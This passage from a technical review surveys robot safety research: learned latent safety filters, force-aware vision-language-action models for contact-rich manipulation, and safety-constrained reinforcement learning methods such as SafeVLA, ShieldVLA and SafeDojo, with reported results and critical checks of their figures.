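The researchers then replayed a movement known to cause a spill, using bags and backgrounds that were not in the training data. The filter prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the classic M&M's, it started to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. The researchers suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar to the training bags, while the world model had not learned how differently they move. A model that predicts force could make the same error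 with steel that looks like foam.

### Replacing the switch with a correction

A filter that switches abruptly to the fallback policy can prevent a spill by never lifting the bag. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, instead choose the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ β·(Q(z, a_safe) − ε)

Here Q(z, a) is the safety value after taking action a in latent state z, a_safe is the fallback policy's action and ε is a small safety margin. The factor β lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the filter intervene earlier. If the fallback action has a value of 0.50, ε is 0.05 and β is 0.9, the filter accepts any action with a value of at least 0.455. The filter's rule is a barrier condition that uses a learned function instead of one designed by an engineer.

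The original latent filter's safety value, V, does not work well here. The filter's classifier output, ℓ, jumps from "safe" to "failed", so most actions look equally safe until just before a failure. The new method penalises steep changes in ℓ during training, which makes V smoother without more labels. The original filter is also trained mainly on the fallback policy's cautious actions, so it estimates V poorly for the actions the task policy proposes. The new method trains on equal amounts of data from both policies.

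The filter chooses an action by evaluating thousands of candidates at once, which takes about 10 milliseconds for 7,600. If none satisfies the condition, it uses the fallback.

The researchers repeated the Skittles task with a policy that had learned both safe and unsafe grips. They used three starting arrangements, with 20 trials of each:

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted safely |
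|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Abrupt switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier without smoothing | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Latent barrier function | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Switching eliminated spills, but every trial that would have ended in a spill ended with the task unfinished instead. The latent barrier function guided the robot to a safe grip in all 20 trials from the starting state that otherwise always led to a spill. It succeeded in only 40% of trials from the starting state with mixed behaviour, partly because its corrections sometimes led the policy into situations outside its training data. With no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence.

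### Changing the constraint at run time

These filters learn one kind of failure, and a new constraint normally requires retraining. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user specify the constraint with an image. For a robot sweeping sweets across a table, the user might supply a picture of sweets in a forbidden area. The margin then depends on how similar the current latent state is to that picture.

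The similarity measure has to reflect what matters for safety, so the researchers trained a small network on 300 recordings labelled with the positions of the sweets. They trained the filter by treating random images from the world model's data as failures, so it would learn to avoid whichever image it was given. They used a separate set of labelled images to set how similar a state must be to count as a failure.

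In the hardware test, the researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeps toward different forbidden areas. AnySafe kept the sweets at least the required distance away in more than 98% of measurements. The comparison method, which used one of three fixed filters, each trained for one area, did worse. When the forbidden area lay between two of the trained ones, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the fixed filters did.

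The statistical guarantee covers only whether the similarity measure recognises a failure, not whether V predicts it correctly or the fallback avoids it. Agrawal and colleagues also limit the method to constraints that appear in the world model's training data. A picture can specify an area of a table, but not a 15 N limit on how hard the robot may press.

### A filter for objects held in the hand

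A small movement can make a robot hand drop an object it was holding stably. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, using a 16-joint hand that had to move a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck into requested positions.

Their filter adds a correction to every command instead of waiting for a predicted failure. It learns in simulation, where each step without a drop earns

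r = 1/(1 + w·‖δ‖²/16)

where δ is the correction for the 16 joints and w sets the cost of correcting. An uncorrected step earns the full reward of 1, but a drop ends the trial and all future reward. Since the filter receives w as an input, an engineer can adjust its caution without retraining it.

The researchers ran the real hand for 13.3 hours, covering 4,800 goals at six wrist orientations. One version of the policy received the object's position from a motion-capture system, and the other used only a depth camera on the wrist. Each row of the table covers 1,200 goals:

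| Version | Drops | Goals reached | Average goals reached before first drop, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture, no filter | 16 | 95.2% | 31.8 |
| Motion capture, with filter | 4 | 91.5% | 42.9 |
| Depth camera, no filter | 88 | 71.8% | 17.8 |
| Depth camera, with filter | 46 | 66.7% | 26.0 |

With the depth camera, the filter reduced drops of the wineglass only from 51 to 40, while it reduced drops of the other three objects combined from 37 to 6. The camera often misjudged the wineglass's position, which may explain the difference.

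In simulated tests with the duck, the filter cut the drop rate from 9.1% to 4.5% and still reached 91.3% of goals. A Hamilton-Jacobi filter that adjusted actions had a similar drop rate but reached only 82.0% of goals. Another Hamilton-Jacobi filter, which switched abruptly to a fallback, reached 79.3% and dropped the duck on 8.2% of goals.

Chuang and colleagues found many drops hard to anticipate because an object in a seemingly stable grasp can slip after a barely visible finger movement. They suggest this may favour constant small corrections over a filter that must first recognise an unsafe action. The filter made performance worse in longer tasks that differed from its training. The hand picked up the duck and placed it upright in seven of ten trials without the filter and three of ten with it.

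### What a world model leaves out

A latent filter can only avoid failures that its world model can predict. In the car simulation, the researchers trained one world model on data with no right turns. The resulting filter treated states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. That error made the filter too cautious, but the M&M's tests show that a world model can also make a filter too permissive. Errors in the classifier and the learned value add to those of the world model. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurance, and Kim and colleagues describe such filters as empirical safeguards.

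The encoder may also discard information that the filter needs. If two situations have the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike, even if an action is safe in one and dangerous in the other. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe actions this forces a filter to reject. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and calculate the overlap, which is the fraction of safe examples whose cell also contains a dangerous one.

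Suppose one cell holds 60 safe examples and another holds 40 safe and five dangerous ones. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the whole second cell to block all five dangerous examples, so it also refuses 40 of the 100 safe ones. This share, 40%, is the overlap, and Mootz and colleagues prove that no filter of this kind can refuse a smaller share without letting a dangerous example through.

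They tested three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block that appeared in a different place each time. The encoders received the camera image and the ball's position and speed, so only the image showed the block. The first design used the latent state of an ordinary world model. The second also trained the world model on safety labels. The third left the world model unchanged and added a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

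The researchers set each filter's threshold by conformal calibration. This method uses dangerous examples held back from training to choose a threshold that a new dangerous action should pass no more than 2% of the time:

| Measure | Ordinary world model | World model with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
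| Dangers from the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of dangerous actions overall, but the first accepted 15.3% of those involving the block because its latent state kept almost no information about the block. The researchers also tested the filters on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The first filter distinguished none of the pairs, while the filter with the separate encoder distinguished 86%.

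The separate encoder also preserved the performance of the planner, which reached 72% of goals without any filter. Part of this advantage may come from its classifier, which was trained together with the encoder for this test. The study covers one maze and one world model, so the percentages may be very different for a robot arm.

The 2% bound applies to each dangerous proposal, not to a whole task. If a policy made 50 dangerous proposals, each with an independent 2% chance of being accepted, the chance of accepting at least one would be about 64%. The bound also assumes that dangerous actions in use resemble those in the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues calibrated with random actions and leave a planner's proposals to future work.

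### From visible failures to force

A person can label a spill, a fallen block or a dropped duck from an image, but excessive force often leaves no visible trace. A constraint on drops may even lead the robot to squeeze harder. Zhang and colleagues call force and torque sensing the main safety interface for many contact tasks, but the bag and sweeping filters used only cameras and the arm's position.

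The method does not require a visible failure. With a force sensor, the margin could be 30 N minus the measured force, which needs no human labels and changes gradually where a classifier's output would jump. Predicting the force before contact is harder. The first bag-spilling filter ran once every 67 milliseconds, and the force in the wall example peaks in about a third of that time, so the filter would have to act before the force readings could show how stiff the wall is.

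If the wall were ten times as stiff, the safe speed 2 cm from the wall would fall only from 0.35 to about 0.29 m/s, but at first touch it would fall from 0.21 to 0.07 m/s. A robot that braked for the softer wall would hit the stiffer one with about 95 N. If the stiffness is unknown, the filter must therefore assume a high value or keep the robot's approach slow enough for any surface it might touch.

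Some recent methods use predicted contact to guide a robot's movements, but not as a filter that overrides unsafe ones. *TACTIC* (2026) plans movements in which any part of an arm may touch its surroundings. Its world model predicts when each touch sensor will make contact, and a spring model converts movement beyond that point into a force. The planner adds a penalty, calculated by squaring the amount by which each sensor's force exceeds a threshold and averaging over all the sensors. If only one of 100 sensors exceeds the threshold, by 10 N, the penalty is just 1, and the planner may still choose the movement if it helps the task enough. *TacForeSight* (2026) predicts upcoming touch from the forces and torques at the wrist and uses the prediction to guide control.

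Research on robotic dressing comes closer to a force filter. Kim and colleagues cite work from 2024 that filters actions with a learned model of force feedback, and they distinguish this approach from filters based on latent states.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) presents a method for formally verifying that a robot's kinetic energy stays below pain and injury thresholds when it may contact a person. The method uses reachability analysis to determine whether a possible contact could trap part of the body or leave it free to recoil, then applies the thresholds for that body part and type of contact. In experiments, the robot met these limits while working significantly faster than with earlier methods. A robot that washes or massages someone would still need a separate limit on steady force.

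## Why do large pretrained robot models struggle in contact?

A safety filter can work with any policy, and general-purpose robots now usually use a VLA as their policy. These models can fetch objects and fold shirts, but they do much worse when they have to press on something. In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Stanford University trained π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on 100 demonstrations of plug insertion, but it inserted the plug in only 12 of 40 trials. Their tests suggest that π0.5's training method contributes at least as much to these failures as its lack of force readings.

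### From camera image to motor torque

A typical VLA consists of two networks, with a conventional controller beneath them. The larger network, the vision-language backbone, has learned from images and text on the web. It turns the camera images and the instruction into numbers that describe the scene and the task. The smaller network, the action generator, turns these numbers and the arm's current position into an action chunk, a short sequence of commands. The controller then converts each command into motor torques. *FAVLA* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a backbone with 2.6 billion parameters and an action generator with 300 million, which produces chunks of 32 commands.

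Many VLAs generate the chunk by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a movement. This lets the model choose one of several good movements instead of averaging them. For training, the developer mixes a demonstrated chunk a₀ with random noise ε:

a_τ = (1 − τ)·a₀ + τ·ε

The noise level τ lies between 0 (no noise) and 1 (only noise). The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the backbone's output, and learns to predict ε − a₀, the noise minus the demonstrated movement. Suppose a demonstrated movement is 0.2 in the model's units and the noise is 1.0. At τ = 0.5, the mixture is 0.6 and the correct prediction is 0.8. Subtracting half the prediction from the mixture recovers the demonstrated movement, 0.2.

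When the robot is working, there is no demonstration to mix in, so the network starts from pure noise at τ = 1 and moves to τ = 0 in small steps, making a new prediction at each step. FAVLA uses ten steps.

### What slow updates cost

While the robot carries out a chunk, the model normally does not react to anything new. Suppose a chunk moves the tool at 50 mm/s for a third of a second, and the tool touches the example wall just as the chunk begins. At this speed, the impact force of the 2 kg tool peaks at only about 7 N. But the remaining commands carry the tool 16.7 mm further. If a rigid position controller follows them exactly, the force reaches about 167 N, more than five times the 30 N limit.

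Faster updates reduce this force in proportion, but a soft controller reduces it much more:

| Time between updates | Movement into the wall | Force with rigid tracking | Force with a controller at 500 N/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 50 mm | 500 N | 24 N |
| 333 ms | 16.7 mm | 167 N | 7.9 N |
| 100 ms | 5 mm | 50 N | 2.4 N |
| 74 ms | 3.7 mm | 37 N | 1.8 N |
| 39 ms | 1.9 mm | 19 N | 0.9 N |

The soft controller only partly solves the problem because many tasks need force. To insert a plug, for example, the robot must overcome the friction of the socket. If that takes 20 N, the model must command a setpoint well beyond the surface and determine how far to push and when to stop.

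### Precision failures and force failures

Parés-Morlans and colleagues sort the failures of VLAs in contact into two kinds. In a precision failure, the robot cannot make the small corrections the task requires. For example, a plug lands on the rim of the socket, and the force builds as the robot keeps pressing. In a force failure, the robot does not respond properly to force. It may guide the plug into the socket but stop before the sharp rise in force that marks a fully seated plug, or keep pushing a key that has already reached the end of the lock.

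The Stanford team traces precision failures partly to the noise levels used in training. Demonstrated movements are large in free space but shrink almost to zero in contact, just when the plug hides the socket from the camera. Each training example gets a random noise level, τ, and the usual schedule puts only about 9% of the draws below 0.2. At higher levels, the noise can obscure half-millimetre corrections, so the model gets little practice at making them. The team's schedule puts about 55% of the draws below 0.2 and requires no extra data or change to the network.

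On 20 plug demonstrations kept out of training, the new schedule reduced reconstruction error by 5–13% for movements under 5 mm and by 2–7% for movements of 12–20 mm. This fits the explanation, although the improvement is modest.

FACT combines the schedule with force inputs, which are meant to address force failures. The action generator receives force readings in two ways. The current reading rescales the signals in every layer, so the model can become more sensitive once contact begins. The readings from the previous two seconds enter as separate inputs, because a force of 10 N can mean a jam if it is still rising or a seated plug if it has settled. The sensor reads close to zero for most of a demonstration, so the layers that process force learn only from moments of contact.

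### What the Stanford tests found

The researchers used a Franka arm with a force sensor at the wrist. The model issued commands 15 times a second, and an impedance controller turned them into torques 1,000 times a second. For comparison, they rebuilt two earlier force-aware designs on π0.5. One was TA-VLA, which condenses two seconds of force readings into a single input. The other came from *ForceVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and uses a set of small expert networks to combine the current force with the backbone's output. Every model trained on the same 100 demonstrations per task and then had 40 trials at each task:

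| Task | π0.5 | π0.5 with new schedule | FACT | ForceVLA | TA-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug insertion | 30% | 50% | 57.5% | 32.5% | 30% |
| USB insertion | 37.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Button push | 12.5% | 57.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Key insertion | 15% | 37.5% | 60% | 42.5% | 15% |
| Board erasing | 100% | 87.5% | 90% | 77.5% | 97.5% |
| **Mean** | **39%** | **56%** | **66%** | **40.5%** | **37.5%** |

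Without any force data, the schedule alone accounts for 17 points of FACT's 27-percentage-point improvement over π0.5. Its largest effect was on the button task, which the researchers had classed as a test of force rather than precision, so failures of force and precision are harder to separate than the diagnosis implies.

The improvement in USB insertion was not statistically significant (p = 0.249). The significance tests compared FACT only with the original π0.5 and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the separate contribution of the force inputs is less certain. On the button task, adding these inputs raised successes from 23 to 30 out of 40, a difference that could be due to chance.

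Successes at board erasing fell from 40 to 36. The researchers tested only for improvements, so their statistics could not detect a decline. They blame the failures on poor visual alignment, which left part of the mark uncovered, and say the impedance controller was largely responsible for keeping the eraser on the board. A model with no force readings could therefore erase the board every time. Excluding this task, the mean success rate rises from 24% for π0.5 to 60% for FACT.

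A trial counted as a success if the robot finished within 60 seconds, no matter how hard it pressed, so the 66% success rate doesn't measure how often the robot would have exceeded a force limit.

The method also helped other models. FACT raised plug insertion success from 32.5% to 70% on π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The schedule alone raised plug insertion success from 40% to 65% on GR00T N1, a VLA with a different design. Adding the schedule to ForceVLA improved results on plug insertion and the button task, but lowered key insertion success from 42.5% to 30%.

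### Do the models use their force readings?

A model can have a force sensor and still learn to ignore it. To check for this, Parés-Morlans and colleagues retrained each force-aware model with random noise in place of the force readings. If the readings matter, success should fall:

| Model | Plug, real force → noise | Key, real force → noise | Button, real force → noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACT | 57.5% → 40% | 60% → 5% | 75% → 17.5% |
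| ForceVLA | 32.5% → 40% | 42.5% → 15% | 12.5% → 17.5% |
| TA-VLA | 30% → 22.5% | 15% → 25% | 20% → 12.5% |

FACT clearly relied on force for the key and button tasks, and ForceVLA relied on it for the key task. The other changes were not statistically significant. The researchers designed the key task to require force by using keys that looked identical but had different lengths.

However, the test exaggerates how much force readings add. With noise in place of force, FACT succeeded in only 5% of key trials, while a model with the same schedule and no force inputs succeeded in 37.5%. Part of the drop must therefore come from the noise harming performance. With real force readings, FACT's success rate was higher than that of the model without force inputs by 22.5 percentage points on the key and 17.5 on the button.

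The recent history mattered more than the current reading. Removing the history lowered FACT's success rate on the button task from 75% to 12.5%, while removing the current reading lowered it only to 50%.

### Where to add force, and when to use it

Simply adding raw force readings to a pretrained model's inputs does little. *ForceVLA2* (Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean success rate of 17% for π0 with the readings and 18% without them. *FAWAM* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 7.5 percentage points from the same change to a different model.

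Where force readings enter the model can greatly affect its success rate. When Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues fed them into the backbone's pathway, success fell to 5%, while feeding them into the action side gave up to 66%. Their model, ForceVLA2, instead gives the backbone a short text about the current stage of the task, and moves to the next stage when its estimate of progress passes a threshold. But FAVLA works well even though it feeds past force readings into its backbone, along with newer readings into its action generator. The backbone can evidently learn to handle force, though this may depend on how the developer encodes the readings.

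Models also need to learn when force is informative. In FAVLA, a learned weight sets how much force influences each layer of the action generator. When Li, Tang and colleagues fixed this weight at 0.5, the success rate in gear assembly fell from 90% to zero. In some trials the gripper released the gear before touching anything, perhaps because the model responded to the force signal as if the task were complete.

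*FR-VLA* (2026) describes a model that infers from the images and the instruction whether the robot is in contact, and weights the force readings accordingly. In one trial, a cable plug jammed twice. Each time, the robot pulled back and the force fell almost to zero, but the model kept using the force readings until the plug was in. A simpler version that used the readings only when the force was large succeeded in 70% of gear assembly trials, compared with 90% for the full model.

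During steady wiping, however, FR-VLA learned to suppress its force input, since a constant reading adds little information about what to do next. This helps the model wipe, but it could be a weakness in a robot that washes skin, because a steady force may be too high from the start.

### Reacting between updates

FAVLA shortens the delay by running its small action generator more often than its large backbone. The backbone predicts how much the force is about to vary. When the predicted variation is small, the action generator runs once per backbone pass, which gives 13.5 updates a second. When it is large, the action generator runs up to four times per pass, each time with the latest force readings, which gives up to 25.8 updates a second.

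FAWAM uses a world model that predicts future images, and an action generator that predicts both the robot's movements and the wrench they should produce. Both run only once a second. Ten times a second, a small network compares the predicted wrench with the measured one and corrects the remaining commands. This network learned from 20 recordings per task in which a person stepped in to correct the robot. When He and colleagues disturbed the task, for example by tilting the board during erasing, the robot succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with the corrector and 3 of 20 without it.

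The corrector steers toward the force the model predicts, which may not be safe. If the measured force is lower than predicted, the robot may press harder. He and colleagues also smooth the sensor signal with a 10 Hz filter, which would reduce a spike as short as the one in the wall example.

The force-aware models differ mainly in where force enters and how fast they respond to it:

| Model | Where force enters | Updates per second | Mean success in its own tests | Comparison model | Average peak force |
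|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForceVLA | Between backbone and action generator | 15 in the Stanford tests | Up to 80%, on plug insertion | – | 10.9 N (gears), 12.6 N (box), in FAVLA's tests |
| ForceVLA2 | Stage prompts and action generator, which also outputs a target force | 15 | 66%, five tasks | π0.5: 31% | – |
| FAVLA | Backbone and every layer of the action generator | 13.5–25.8 | 88.8%, five tasks | π0: 43.1% | 7.6 N (gears), 10.9 N (box) |
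| FR-VLA | Action generator, weighted by contact phase | – | 58.3%, six stages of five tasks | Best alternative: 37.5% | – |
| FAWAM | Action generator and corrector | 1, with corrections at 10 | 85%, four tasks | π0.5: 47.5% | – |

The success rates cannot be used to rank the models, because each team chose its own tasks, robot and demonstrations. ForceVLA's advantage, for example, varied widely between tests. *ForceVLA* reports an average improvement of 23.2% over models based on π0. In four other teams' tests, its lead over a model without force was about 26 percentage points (FAVLA), 17 (ForceVLA2), 16 (FAWAM) and 1.5 (Stanford). Those teams were comparing ForceVLA with their own designs and may have tuned it less carefully, but a developer still could not safely predict from one set of results how much it would improve success on a new task.

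### Lower average force is not a limit

Li, Tang and colleagues found that FAVLA's peak force per trial averaged 7.6 N when fitting a gear, compared with 12.5 N for π0. When flipping a cardboard box, it averaged 10.9 N, compared with 12.8 N for π0.

Faster updates helped in both tasks. With the action generator fixed at its slowest rate, the average force was 9.2 N for the gear and 14.1 N for the box. The learned weighting of force made a larger difference on the gear task. Adding it to a version that already had adaptive updates cut the average force from 12.0 to 7.6 N, which the researchers attribute to better alignment and fewer collisions. On the box task, it raised success from 80% to 95% but also raised the average force slightly, from 10.1 to 10.9 N.

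An average of peak forces can hide a dangerous trial, since four trials that peak at 4 N and one that peaks at 22 N also average 7.6 N. The averages may also exclude failed trials. *FAVLA* refers to all trials in its text, but a table note suggests that only successful ones count. If so, the averages leave out any failed trial in which the robot jammed the gear.

The forces also rose in unfamiliar conditions. With a smaller gear that was not in the training data, FAVLA's average peak force rose from 7.6 to 13.6 N. With a more slippery object in the flipping task, it reached 15.2 N, slightly more than TA-VLA's 14.6 N. FAVLA has learned to press more gently on parts like those in its demonstrations, but its training does not prevent it from pressing harder on others.

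ForceVLA2 comes closer to controlling force directly, because it outputs a target force as well as a movement. In one demonstration, the researchers lowered the base of a bottle just before the robot pressed it, and the robot followed the bottle down and completed the press. They also report that the model avoided overloading the arm in tasks where other models did not. But the target force is still a prediction, and it can be wrong. ForceRFT tries to improve contact through further training, and CompliantVLA-adaptor does so through a layer beneath the model. A hard limit, however, requires a check that does not depend on the model's predictions.

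### Why force data are scarce

A VLA gets its general knowledge from images and text, which do not record contact forces. Robot recordings only partly make up for this. According to Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues, the Open X-Embodiment collection contains more than a million recordings from 22 robots, but only some of its datasets include force. The part of FAWAM that predicts video leaves out force because He and colleagues lacked a large set of videos with matching force readings.

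Force data is therefore usually introduced in the last stage of training, through a small number of demonstrations. FAVLA was trained on 310 recordings of five tasks and ForceVLA2 on 1,000. Each model's recordings came from one type of arm, so the model has little basis for learning which features of the force signal come from the task and which come from the robot.

Such recordings are slow to make, partly because a person operating a robot remotely cannot normally feel what it touches. The Stanford team used a handle that pushes back on the operator's hand. Li, Tang and colleagues turned force into sound, with a different pitch for each of the wrench's six components and a louder tone for a larger force.

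Developers then discard some detail when they match force readings to camera images. FAVLA's training recordings went from 200 force readings a second to 30, and FR-VLA's from 50 to 10. At 30 readings a second, a recording would miss about half the violations as short as the one in the wall example, and at 10 it would miss most of them. So a demonstration can contain an excessive force that does not appear in the training data.

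Some models use touch sensors in the fingers instead of a force sensor at the wrist. Touch sensors work even when the hand hides the object, but Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues argue that estimating force from touch is indirect and noisy. Other models need touch sensors only during training. *FR-VLA* cites HapticVLA, which transfers what a touch-sensitive model has learned to a second model that works without touch. This makes the robot cheaper but removes the measurement that would reveal an unexpectedly stiff surface.

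Recordings of failures are even scarcer than force readings, because demonstrations mostly show the task done well. FAWAM's 20 corrected recordings per task are an exception, though He and colleagues acknowledge that these may not cover the many ways a task can go wrong. Automatic labelling helps only in part. FR-VLA's software marks the start of contact when the force departs from its resting value by at least 5 N for 0.3 seconds, but it would also need a force limit for the object to label a contact as too hard.

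## Can safety be trained into a pretrained robot model?

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training objective for a VLA, which is to maximise the probability of the actions in its demonstrations. Under this objective, a mistake that breaks a cup counts no more than one that wastes a second. Several teams have therefore continued the training with reinforcement learning and a cost function for unsafe behaviour. They report far fewer collisions, but their cost functions do not measure contact force.

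### What changes with a large model

A simulator can give a small contact policy an exact penalty for every newton of force over the limit. A vision-language-action (VLA) model works mainly from camera images, which aren't labeled for danger. Its developers must take the penalty from a simulator or train another network to estimate danger from the images.

Trials also take a lot of time and computation. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) trained a simulated household robot to fetch objects, using 25 million steps and about 700 GPU-hours. At ten steps a second, a real robot would need 29 days of nonstop training and would cause real collisions along the way.

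Further training can also erode a model's other skills, because the same weights that steer the arm past a vase also store those skills. *SafeDojo* (2026) limits this with a method that stops rewarding an update once it has cut an action's probability by 20% or raised it by 28%. ForceRFT instead leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains a small network to correct its commands. The ShieldVLA and SafeDojo experiments mostly tested the kinds of task used in training, so they provide little evidence about whether the models lost other skills.

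### SafeVLA provokes the hazards first

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, model the safety requirements, provoke unsafe behaviour, constrain the policy and then check the result. They provoke unsafe behaviour deliberately because a robot in an ordinary room may meet too few hazards to learn from. Their benchmark, Safety-CHORES, has millions of distinct simulated scenes built around five kinds of hazard. Tayal and Nambi, who adapt these categories for their own method, describe the corresponding mistakes:

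| Hazard | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Corner | Getting stuck or colliding in a tight space |
| Blind spot | Hitting an object that the robot saw earlier but no longer sees |
| Fragile collection | Disturbing delicate or stacked objects |
| Critical point | Unsettling a precariously placed object, even indirectly |
| Dangerous equipment | Touching something sharp, hot, electrical or likely to fall |

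The robot is a simulated Stretch, a wheeled base with an extending arm and two cameras. It navigates homes and fetches objects. Training maximises task reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit, using the Lagrangian method described earlier.

SafeVLA reports average improvements of 83.58% in safety and 3.85% in task performance over the best previous method, all in simulation. The worst unsafe behaviour fell to one thirty-fifth of its previous level. Tayal and Nambi's tests suggest that the benefit depends on the task. In navigation, SafeVLA's average cost was 86% lower than that of a model trained without a safety cost, but it was only 36% lower in fetching, where the robot also has to handle objects.

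The SafeVLA team also reports that the learned constraints carry over to unfamiliar scenes and tasks. Tayal and Nambi found less robustness when they changed the colours in the scene. SafeVLA's safety cost rose from 1.82 to 3.42 in navigation and from 8.98 to 15.1 in fetching, but its success rate fell by only three to five percentage points, so a developer who monitored success alone would hardly notice the loss of safety. Changing the lighting raised the navigation cost slightly and lowered the fetching cost.

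The policy in Safety-CHORES has only 20 fixed actions, such as moving forward, extending the arm and picking something up. It can learn not to touch a vase, but it has no action for pressing on one more gently.

### ShieldVLA asks whether the robot can still recover

Lagrangian training applies the penalty everywhere. A robot that passes close to an obstacle but could easily stop receives the same kind of penalty as one about to hit it, which can make the policy too conservative. Tayal and Nambi's method, ShieldVLA, removes the penalty wherever the robot can still recover.

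It trains a safety critic to estimate the smallest safety margin that lies ahead, the quantity used in reachability analysis. If Q is this estimate for the policy's intended action and δ a small threshold, each training update follows one of two rules:

- If Q > δ, improve the policy for task reward and ignore safety.
- If Q ≤ δ, ignore the reward and change the action in the direction that raises Q.

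In the tasks with continuous movement, the critic assumes that the robot will keep following its current policy, so "recoverable" means recoverable by that policy, not by the best possible one.

The method still has a cost budget and a Lagrangian weight, though the weight applies only in states that the critic classifies as unsafe. The final policies did not always stay within the budget. In the arm task, the average test cost was 3.50, against a training budget of 2.

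#### Safety scores from a vision-language model

The critic needs a safety margin for every image, and nobody has labelled the images. Tayal and Nambi use a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to score each image from 0 to 1 on several separate dangers. For the wheeled robot, the questions and their weights are:

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
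| Is the robot heading toward it? | 4 |
| Is the robot touching it? | 5 |
| How much of it is hidden? | 2 |
| How little room is left to manoeuvre? | 3 |

The weighted sum ρ runs from 0 to 19. A logistic regression converts it into a margin, ℓ = −(aρ + b), by fitting a and b to one label per trial, which records whether anything unsafe happened. With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = −5, an image with ρ = 6 has a margin of 2, and one with ρ = 14 has a margin of −2. The labels are crude because every image from an unsafe trial counts as unsafe, including those from before anything unsafe happened.

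Tayal and Nambi also use a larger model to improve the questions. They give it pairs of images that the scores ranked in the wrong order, and it generates a question that would have distinguished them. For the wheeled robot, it generated questions about how close the obstacle's edge was and how far the obstacle overlapped the robot's position.

The scores were still poor. Given one safe and one unsafe image from just before contact, the best version ranked them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In home navigation, the figure was 55%. A smaller scoring model did worse, but the wheeled robot trained on its scores succeeded slightly more often (56% versus 54%), with a slightly higher cost.

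Replacing the scores with a plain signal for collision or no collision helps explain why weak scores can be useful. For the wheeled robot, the plain signal cut the average cost from 6.90 to 2.80 but also cut the success rate from 54% to 31%. Both also fell in the arm task. In these two tasks, then, the graded scores made the robot less cautious rather than safer, but in fetching they reduced both the cost and the success rate.

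#### Checking the reported gains

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduces cost by 57% on average and raises the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. Success in these tests normally requires reaching the goal without a violation. Their main results, with 200 trials per task, are:

| Simulated task | Success, SafeVLA → ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA → ShieldVLA | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
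| Car avoiding obstacles | 22% → 32% | 2.66 → 1.30 | 51% |
| Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 34% → 54% | 14.6 → 6.90 | 53% |
| Navigating a home | 59% → 68% | 1.82 → 1.44 | 21% |
| Fetching an object | 34% → 49% | 8.98 → 5.50 | 39% |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% → 45% | 13.4 → 3.50 | 74% |
| **Mean** | **37% → 50%** | – | **47%** |

The reported gain in success rate is correct, since the five differences average 13 percentage points. The cost reduction averages 47%, or 55% if the costs are added together first. The reported 57% is reproduced only if ShieldVLA's cost in the car task is zero. The paper's text gives that value, but its results give 1.30. Another experiment with the same settings also gives a different success rate for the car task, 37%, so the figures may come from different training runs.

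Another comparison separates the effect of the two-part rule from that of the critic. For the wheeled robot, Tayal and Nambi kept the critic but replaced the two-part rule with an ordinary penalty, based on the critic's scores and applied in every state. The cost was 7.80, close to ShieldVLA's 6.90 and far below SafeVLA's 14.6, but the success rate was 33%, no better than SafeVLA's. The critic therefore accounts for most of the reduction in cost, and the two-part rule accounts for nearly all of the gain in success.

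ShieldVLA's costs also stayed below SafeVLA's when the colours and lighting changed, but neither change affects how a surface responds to pressure. Tayal and Nambi give breaches of force limits as a reason for their work, but in all five tasks the cost was based on nearness, collisions or disturbed objects. Even the arm task, run on a simulated Franka, ended as soon as the arm touched the cylinder. All the tests were in simulation, and the researchers describe their safety claims as empirical, not formal.

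### SafeDojo practises in predicted video

SafeDojo replaces the simulator with a world model that predicts video. It uses this model to let the policy practise without moving a robot. The training works as follows:

1. Engineers collect 1,500 simulated trials for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions, and train the world model on them.
2. The policy proposes chunks of eight commands, and the world model predicts the resulting images. For each starting scene, it generates 16 possible trials.
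3. One network scores the predicted images for task success. Another estimates, at every step, the probability that the robot will touch an obstacle.
4. The algorithm compares each trial with the other 15 and makes the better ones more likely. It subtracts a weighted safety cost from the score, adjusting the weight by the Lagrangian method for a budget of 0.2.

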